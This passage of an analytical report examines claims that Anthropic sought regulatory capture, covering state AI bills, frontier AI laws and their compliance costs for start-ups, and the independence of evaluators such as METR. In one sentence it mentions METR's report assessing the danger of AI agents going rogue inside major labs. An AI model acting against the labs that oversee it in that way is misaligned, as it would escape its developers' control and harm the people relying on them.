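American legislators considered about 600 AI bills in 2024, and around 100 became law, according to Albergotti. In 2025 the states introduced more than 1,000, according to *Who Regulates AI?*, a podcast from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes many of the bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures enacted that year, in 38 states.

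Most of these bills dealt with subjects such as deepfakes, chatbots, hiring software and the government's own use of AI. Only a few concerned catastrophic risks from frontier models. The most prominent were SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and legislators in Illinois and Michigan had introduced similar bills. Nobody seems to have published an agreed count by subject, but even 20 frontier safety bills would have been no more than 2% of the 2025 total. Anthropic can't have been principally responsible for the rest unless it was also lobbying for laws on subjects like deepfakes and hiring software, and Sacks offered no evidence of that.

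A fairer test looks only at the measures that opponents of state regulation complained about most:

| Measure | Subject | Anthropic's position | Status when Sacks posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | Not a known campaigner for it | Signed in 2024, delayed until June 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Sought to soften it, then gave it cautious support | Vetoed in 2024 |
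| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Its co-founder called it too broad | Passed, but not yet signed |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Endorsed it | Signed, due to take effect in January 2026 |

Anthropic had endorsed only one of the four. It did so in September 2025, after states had already introduced well over 1,000 AI bills.

The sponsors give a different account of where their laws came from. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, began working on the subject in 2023, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. He presented SB 53 as putting into law the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. In New York, Alex Bores publicly rebutted Clark's criticism of RAISE in June 2025. Politicians like to take credit for their bills, so these accounts aren't neutral, but they agree with the public record,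 in which safety nonprofits appear earlier and more often than Anthropic.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, which critics can cite to support their accusation. But nobody has shown that in 2025 he expected a job there or that the prospect changed the group's advice.

Krishnan's version of the charge holds up better than Sacks's. Most of the leading labs are based in California and all of them sell there, so a single California law can set the rules for the whole country. If SB 53 does that, who influenced it matters more than the number of bills, and Anthropic's public support probably helped it pass. But Wiener, Newsom, the expert group and several nonprofits also influenced it, and TechNet, the trade association for many of Anthropic's competitors, lobbied against it.

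### Was state regulation damaging start-ups?

Sacks's post said that start-ups were already being harmed but gave no evidence of it, and neither did his remarks about Anthropic in May. That October he argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would stifle innovation and help China, Nolan reported. The prediction is reasonable about compliance costs, because a small company can't easily employ lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules.

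None of the four measures in the table was in force at the time. They could still have done some harm, because companies may spend money preparing for a law before it takes effect, and investors may hesitate. Sacks did not name a start-up that had closed, moved or failed to raise money because of state rules. On the May podcast his co-host Jason Calacanis, who invests in start-ups, said he was seeing "many more startups getting created". Investment in AI companies also hit a record in 2025, but so much of it went to a few large labs that the total is weak evidence of how small companies fared.

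### What Sacks stood to gain

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and could keep his role there because he worked for the White House part-time, as a special government employee. Gizmodo responded to his post by asking about his own regulatory capture. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had granted him ethics waivers, stating in them that he was selling most of his AI holdings. Sacks dismissed the article and had lawyers write to the newspaper.

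Sacks's investments in AI start-ups are about as strong as evidence of motive as Anthropic's revenue. Their owners benefit when states can't regulate AI companies, so he had a financial interest in the policy he promoted. His influence is easier to establish than Anthropic's, because his job was to advise the president on AI. Showing that his investments affected policy is much harder. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order before he appointed Sacks, and would probably have picked another opponent of regulation if he hadn't picked him.

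Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked both sides about hypocrisy, since Anthropic was raising billions to build the technology it said it feared. That is a fair question about consistency, but Anthropic could be hypocritical and still be right about a law.

The accusation also circulated among people who shared Sacks's interests. In November he appeared on a16z's podcast in *David Sacks* (2025), an episode billed in its notes as exposing the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies. The hosts included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who were then funding the super PAC network that campaigns against state AI laws.

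### The December order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and he told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. A president can't cancel state laws by himself, so he also told Sacks and another adviser to draft a federal law that would override many of them, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

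The order repeated the argument that a patchwork of rules is hardest on start-ups, but it singled out Colorado's law for criticism, which Anthropic had not supported. White House staff had reportedly gone further in a draft that leaked in November, criticising SB 53 and blaming state laws on people who used fear to pursue regulatory capture. If so, Sacks's accusation came close to becoming the official reason for the policy. The accusation probably didn't cause the policy, since the White House had supported the moratorium months before Sacks made the accusation. Despite the order, Governor Hochul signed RAISE later in December.

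The effect on safety experts is harder to separate from the administration's earlier hostility. On the May podcast, Sacks had suggested that Republicans should treat people behind the safety agenda the way the activist Laura Loomer treats officials she considers disloyal. She campaigns to have them fired. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. The accusation doesn't seem to have frightened the company, which later gave about $40 million to a political group that supports stricter rules.

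### After Claude Mythos Preview

By late March 2026, Sacks had left his post as AI adviser and become co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that he still accused Anthropic of wanting a "permissioning regime" for models and chips, but conceded that its motives might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors. If so, Anthropic's warnings weren't a commercial trick, and the charge of regulatory capture no longer clearly fits Carpenter and Moss's definition, in which an industry steers policy towards its own interests.

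Sacks was right about what Anthropic would eventually request. In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models, and by August Sacks was mocking the idea as a "DMV for AI," according to Fortune (2026).

The administration had started to change course before then. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected partners, including the government. In May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release. Trump postponed the review order because he "didn't like certain aspects" of it, then approved a voluntary version.

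In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, the newsletter writer Alberto describes how the order was meant to work. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models it covered. Developers that took part would give the government access to their models for 30 days before release and become "trusted partners". Alberto argues that customers and investors would treat other developers as second-class, so the government could hold back open models without banning them. He concludes that Anthropic had used a frightening model to lobby for rules much like its own practices.

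That is a better case for influence than anything Sacks offered in 2025, because policy did move towards something Anthropic wanted. But it is incomplete. Alberto himself notes that the New York Times also attributed the change to Sacks's departure and to growing worry in both parties about jobs, privacy and mental health. Officials also had access to Mythos, so they didn't have to rely on Anthropic's description of it. Alberto replies that OpenAI released a model with similar capabilities without any known harm. Anthropic may therefore have exaggerated, although a few weeks is a short time to judge by.

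The government was also in open conflict with Anthropic. After the company and the military failed to agree on terms for using its models, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that discourages military contractors from using a supplier. Anthropic sued. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline while it negotiated.

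A government that Anthropic had captured would hardly have done these things. Anthropic may still have tried, since an attempt at capture can fail, or succeed with one agency while another is hostile. Alberto compares the conflict to professional wrestling, in which rivals only pretend to fight, but he has no evidence that the two sides were secretly cooperating. Losing a $200 million contract and taking products off the market are also expensive, which makes a staged fight less likely.

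Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that by May the White House was slowly moving towards welcoming Anthropic back because its most advanced models were "too powerful to ignore". Sacks's theory left out this kind of influence, which comes from the company's products rather than its warnings. The British government's plans to explore using Anthropic's models are another example.

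## Do the frontier AI laws now in force keep newcomers out?

When Sacks wrote in October 2025 that state regulation was damaging start-ups, none of the frontier safety laws he objected to had taken effect. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start in 2027. As written, the three American laws require very little of a newcomer. The EU's AI Act covers smaller developers and requires more of them.

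### What the laws require

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA archive, *California SB 53*, 2025). Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer", but most of the law's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

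Smaller frontier developers have few duties. They must publish a basic report on each new model, with its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. The clause on civil penalties applies only to large developers, so the state can't use it to fine a smaller one for publishing its report late.

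New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording, including both thresholds and the limit on who pays penalties. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

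The EU has no revenue threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that level.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for most duties | Safety plan, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
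| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Same | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours, a filing every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | **Not yet in effect:** 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Same | Similar to New York's, with a yearly filing and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | **Not yet in effect:** 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit from 2028 |
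| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Over 10²⁵, or designation | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

None of the four laws makes a developer wait for approval before it releases a model. California lets the developer publish its report on release day. The laws therefore don't impose the cost of delay that made a licence so expensive for a newcomer in the worked example.

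New York's and Illinois's laws come closest to licensing through their filing requirements. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended RAISE, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The section gives officials no power to reject a developer because they think its model is dangerous.

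Large developers must also pay the regulator's costs in "pro rata" shares, but neither state's law gives a formula for calculating them. Equal shares would burden the smallest company in the group most, while shares based on revenue wouldn't.

New York's amendments to its RAISE Act helped well-funded newcomers. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, the first version defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, which would have included a start-up with plenty of investment and no sales. It also covered some smaller models that developers had trained on the output of larger ones, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final version defines large developers by revenue instead. The changes to penalties look more like a weakening of the law than a barrier to entry. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE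 Act* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### Which companies the laws cover

No state has published a list of large frontier developers yet, though New York and Illinois will have to publish the names of those that file. Public estimates of computing and revenue suggest that the American laws cover at least OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft have far more than $500 million in revenue, but have disclosed too little about their own models for outsiders to be sure the laws cover them.

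More companies exceed the EU's threshold. By June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified over 30 models, from 12 developers, that it believed were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They included models from the French company Mistral, which were above the EU's threshold but well below the American one. Some of the 12 developers may not sell in the EU, and others have probably passed the threshold since.

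DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 was below both thresholds. It used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. Yet it competed with some of the best models in the world. DeepSeek could therefore enter the market without the extra duties, but its case also shows that a compute threshold can miss a capable model. The Commission can partly fill that gap by designating smaller models, a power with no equivalent in the American laws.

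### Two start-ups

The price of computing gives a sense of how large a company has to be before these thresholds matter. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a developer might use 40% in practice. Training at the American threshold would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 × 10⁷ chip-hours

or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The EU's threshold costs about $14 million. Newer chips would bring both figures down, but failed runs and experiments would add to them.

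Suppose a start-up takes Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, which has 405 billion parameters, and fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of medical text. The fine-tuning takes about 4.9 × 10²¹ operations and costs less than $7,000. The American frontier laws don't apply, because Meta's original training run used only 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

In the EU, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For this model, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost around $18 million. The start-up is about 2,600 times below it. If the start-up crossed the threshold, it would have all the duties for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the threshold would drop to a third of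 10²⁵ operations, or about $5 million of computing, if the start-up couldn't find out or estimate how much computing the original developer had used.

American law is a little less clear about start-ups that fine-tune an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California counts the original training run towards the model's computing total, but defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) leaves out that qualification, so a strict official might argue that the start-up counts as a frontier developer. Even then, it would have only the short list of duties until its revenue passed $500 million. New York exempts companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY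 Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A second start-up trains its own model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and costs about $17 million. The start-up has no duties under the American frontier laws. If it sells the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. It can argue that its model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones, which might well be true, since the leaders now use far more computing. But if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so waiting for an answer would be risky.

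It then raises more money and spends about $280 million on a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, while its annual revenue is $60 million. California now counts it as a frontier developer, but not a large one. If its revenue reaches $600 million two years later, the heavier duties for large developers begin the following January. From 2028, Illinois will also require it to hire an auditor, starting 90 days after it qualifies as large.

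European fines could hurt a newcomer much more than American ones. The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a company with €60 million in turnover, that is a quarter of a year's sales. The Act requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate, so a start-up would be unlikely to pay the maximum, but its investors would still have to consider that risk.

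### What compliance costs

Few people have published compliance estimates for these laws. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, asked several AI models to estimate how many hours a company would need to comply with RAISE in the first year. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. He studied the 2025 bill, which differs from the final law, and nobody knows how accurate AI models are at this task.

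At $150 an hour, the highest estimate of compliance work comes to about $420,000, or 0.3% of the $140 million it costs to train one model at the threshold. If that estimate were ten times too low, compliance would still cost only 3% of the training run, and less than 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million cutoff. Smaller developers wouldn't have to do most of the work.

A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a company would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system. The estimate was based on standard figures for how long administrative tasks take. The study is often cited as evidence that the AI Act is expensive, but it covered high-risk systems such as hiring software. General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act, and the duties for those models didn't exist at the time of the study.

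Those duties could easily cost more than paperwork, because developers have to test their models against attack and protect them from theft. A hypothetical safety and security team of five people at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, which is about 9% of the cost of the second start-up's first training run and about 1% of the cost of a run at the American threshold. That probably wouldn't stop a company that had already raised $17 million for computing, but it might lead one to train a slightly smaller model or delay its launch in Europe.

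Having separate state laws adds to the cost, though the two law firms that wrote about Illinois disagree about how much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have become a national standard in practice. Levi and colleagues, of Skadden, describe an "emerging patchwork". The first description fits the laws better because their main definitions are nearly identical. A start-up below $500 million could mostly publish the same report everywhere and send any incident report to all three states within 72 hours. Large developers face more duplication because New York and Illinois have separate filings and fees.

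### Who has entered since 2023

New developers have kept entering the field. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all started in 2023. By early 2025 xAI had trained a model that Epoch AI estimates was above the American threshold. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2024 and 2025, each raised billions of dollars when they had little or nothing to sell.

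Open-weight developers have also stayed close to the leaders. Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of models with similar scores across many benchmarks, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Benchmarks don't measure everything customers want. Some open-weight developers also train partly on the output of closed models, and they might fall further behind if the closed labs prevented this. Even so, such a short lead suggests that the leading companies haven't shut out their competitors.

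Investment is much more concentrated. The funding tracker Crunchbase counted about $202 billion invested in AI companies in 2025, around two-fifths of it in developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic took the largest shares. Safety laws can't explain much of this because SB 53 wasn't yet in effect and the others were unfinished or very new. Training leading models had become extremely expensive, which gave investors a simpler reason to put money into a few companies.

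This evidence doesn't show that strict laws would be harmless. Most of these companies entered before any of the four laws applied to them, and the American laws would have spared them most duties anyway. Investors were also so eager to fund AI that they might have done so despite a moderate regulatory cost. Several of the new open-weight developers are Chinese, and an American licensing requirement wouldn't have prevented them from starting. None of these companies had to wait six months for permission to release a model, so we can't infer from their success how many would have survived that wait.

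The count also leaves out companies that never started. The study of GDPR and Google's app store could compare millions of apps before and after the law took effect. Frontier AI has a few dozen developers at most, and they rarely disclose how much computing they use, so even a real effect would be hard to detect. From 2027, the lists in New York and Illinois should show how many companies exceed the revenue threshold. If several developers stopped just short of 10²⁶ operations, that would be better evidence of a barrier than anything available now.

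### How the barrier could grow

The worry about fixed thresholds is that ordinary companies will cross them as technology advances. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the cost of a training run at 10²⁶ operations would drop from $140 million to about $23 million in five years. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the number of models above that level would grow from about 10 in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

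In the United States, the revenue threshold would still exempt most of those developers from the heavier duties. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions so that they keep applying to the frontier and to well-resourced developers. The legislature can ignore its advice. The problem is greater in the EU, which has no revenue threshold. The Commission must adjust its compute threshold when technological changes make this necessary, but it has kept the threshold at 10²⁵ even though the leading labs passed it years ago.

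The revenue threshold may slightly discourage companies from growing past it, as in the worked example, though compliance probably costs no more than the 2% of revenue assumed there. The threshold isn't indexed to inflation, so it will fall in real terms. The rule on affiliates may even help independent start-ups. If a large technology company buys control of a small frontier developer, the developer immediately counts as large, which makes it slightly less attractive to buy.

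Audit duties may well spread. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits, but only from 2030, so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" had time to grow, as an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put it. California dropped the requirement. New York also removed an audit duty from RAISE, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), but Illinois then adopted one. SB 53 also says that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

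Illinois currently requires audits only of large developers, and the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether its model is safe to release. Extending the requirement to smaller companies would be riskier for competition if there were few qualified auditors, because the large labs could book them first. If lawmakers also required developers to pass an audit before releasing a model, newcomers would wait longer to release theirs. None of the enacted laws both requires audits of smaller companies and makes passing one a condition of release.

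Open-weight developers have a better case against the EU's law than against the American ones. Under California's law, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying the model, so the developer has to publish the same report as other developers. But the law doesn't require a developer to be able to recall a model or monitor everyone who uses it. A developer has to report an incident only after discovering it, and its safety plan has to explain how it protects *unreleased* weights, which leaves it free to publish others. A large open-weight developer may still find it harder to write a convincing plan, because users can remove the safeguards it describes.

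The EU exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but only if they don't pose systemic risk. The developer of an open-weight model that does pose systemic risk has to reduce risks, track serious incidents and protect the model from theft, just as a closed developer does. Protection from theft means little once anyone can download the model, and incidents are hard to track when users run it on their own computers. The developer may comply in other ways if it can show that they are adequate. These requirements are probably the most serious barrier in any of the four laws, and they would become a bigger one if officials decided that only a developer with continuing control over its model could reduce the risks enough.

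Even so, computing costs are a much larger obstacle than compliance for a company that wants to compete at the frontier. The $140 million figure covers one successful training run at the American threshold, excluding researchers' pay and experiments, and the leading models cost more to train. Epoch AI researchers found in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. SB 53 also addresses this barrier by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant for researchers and smaller developers who couldn't otherwise afford the machines. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

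## How independent of the labs are their allies?

Companies can influence officials without lobbying them, by paying for the experts, staff and news coverage that officials rely on. Critics say Anthropic's investors do this through nonprofits that warn of catastrophe, and through METR, a nonprofit that tests the company's models. Some of the financial ties are real, but the opinion columns that list them contain mistakes.

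### How influence reaches officials

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. No interviewee was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and academic capture, in which industry money shapes research, in 10.

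Although the experts worried about weak regulation, most didn't think American AI policy had been captured yet. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

These interviews show which kinds of influence well-placed people had noticed, but not whether that influence changed any laws. The table may have prompted some answers. The study covered only corporate influence, so it is limited evidence about safety nonprofits. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, a think tank whose independence critics question, and gifts to RAND paid for the research.

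AIAL used news articles instead. Its researchers based their list of 27 mechanisms on earlier studies and their own discussions. They had collected 25 of the 100 articles themselves and found the other 75, all from Reuters, through a systematic search. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the results depend heavily on who chose the articles.

The labels were also hard to apply. Two people labelled each article, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. Some of the mechanisms, such as hyping a product or ignoring copyright law, needn't involve an attempt to change regulation. AIAL says the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The list of mechanisms is still a useful guide to which relationships to check.

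### The investors who also fund safety work

Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also took part, according to the announcement. Two columns from the autumn of 2026 disagree about who led the round. Wilcox (2026), in The Blaze, correctly names Tallinn, but Erick Erickson, in Townhall, names Moskovitz. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written nearly all of his column.

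Moskovitz and Tallinn also fund work on AI risk. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

There are family ties as well. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties predate Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant page disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher.

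These donors still have a conflict of interest after disclosing it, but the dates are evidence against the claim that they invented the danger to sell Anthropic's products. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work by 2015, and Tallinn had started earlier. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and first sold Claude in 2023. The timing is weaker evidence when it comes to grants that Open Philanthropy made after Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

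In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic's rising share price finances a "regulatory capture machine" of nonprofits (Bass (2026) posted the allegation on X). Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* didn't verify his claims, but it sets out the Forbes estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's stake. They moved their shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the shares at $500 million that November, and later put the holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation, that would be

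0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion

Bass wrote that the shares were worth "more than" $7.7 billion, which turns a maximum into a minimum.

Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". This answers a charge of personal enrichment, but not the one Bass made. If Anthropic's shares rise, the foundation has more to give away, so organisations that hope for its grants have some reason to want Anthropic to do well. Bass exaggerates when he says that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and was giving away large sums long before he owned any Anthropic shares.

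### Fellows, researchers and reporters

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December it reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had played a key role in President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting rule for large models.

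The RAND case is the better evidence of influence, because it links a donor to experts and those experts to a policy. It doesn't show capture that keeps out competitors, because the reporting rule targeted the largest developers, including Anthropic, and no open model of the time came close to its threshold. RAND could have reached the same view without the grants, since its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on catastrophic risks for years.

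The effects of the fellowships are harder to establish, because knowing who paid a fellow doesn't show what advice the fellow gave or whether anyone took it. Politico reported that companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also supported AI fellows placed in Congress by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to back "the most extreme" regulation, which would help the companies even if every fellow gave honest advice.

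Moskovitz's philanthropy also helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. According to Wilcox, the centre offers news organisations grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed fellows at outlets including the Guardian. He says the public should ask who pays for coverage of the industry, which is reasonable, but he doesn't identify any article that a donor influenced. Companies can also shape coverage without paying for it. AIAL cites an analysis in which 67% of the New York Times' quotations on AI came from technology company representatives and 6% from civil society.

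The safety groups often haven't supported the labs on important bills, though they presumably would if they worked for them. The Center for AI Safety is another recipient of Open Philanthropy grants, but its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which the labs opposed or tried to soften. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which proposed a pause that would have applied to Anthropic too.

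This makes it unlikely that Anthropic controls these groups, but they could still be useful to it. Safety groups and Anthropic both supported SB 53 in 2025. Anyone alleging capture would have to show that the law helps Anthropic at the public's expense, and evidence about who funded the law's supporters isn't enough to show that.

### METR

METR began as a team inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and some of its staff came from Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR is best known for estimating how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. In September 2026, Dario Amodei named it as an example of the evaluators he wanted labs to let inside.

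David Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", Townhall reported. Bass said that METR was on Anthropic's payroll. METR says that it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, and its funding page rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes described an earlier, looser policy in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. It allowed some lab employees to donate, though not senior decision-makers, if their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

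The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. METR's list of supporters doesn't include Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. It includes Britain's AI Security Institute, several foundations and the Audacious Project, a group of donors that provided METR's first large grant. The list isn't exhaustive, and some of the money comes through pooled funds, so Moskovitz may still have contributed indirectly.

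The same list supports a different version of the accusation. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving, and money from Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded. Both men invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR's rule covers employees of AI companies but doesn't mention their investors. This is a gap, though probably a modest one, because METR has many donors. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months.

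METR's social ties to the labs may matter more than its funding. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify some METR employees from auditing Anthropic. He also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR also depends on the labs for free use of their models, so even a lab that has never paid METR could punish it.

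METR has nevertheless published results that the labs can't have wanted. In a 2025 trial, it found that experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. Many of the developers were using Claude. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, listed in its *Why donate?*, assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

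The trial is better evidence of independence than the report about rogue agents. Critics such as Bass think alarming reports help sell AI, so they wouldn't consider that report unwelcome to Anthropic, but they can't easily say that about the trial's finding that the tools slowed people down.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive the same kind of access as employees and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of that standard, but it's doubtful that it meets the operational part, because it relies on Anthropic for access.

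Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and admitted that pooled or government funding would be better. The American Conservative puts the fee at $1 billion over five years, which would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue each year. But Accenture also sells consulting services built on Claude, which gives it a second reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The critics have focused much more on METR.

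### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," but many people decided that it was.

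Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He had worked there for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He also said he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. His post is therefore better evidence of what researchers fear than of misconduct at Anthropic. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and said the company had no plan yet.

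Erickson's column makes the fullest case that someone orchestrated the resignation:

- The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about it 18 minutes before Coxon posted.
- The first three accounts to promote the post belonged to people who run groups funded through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
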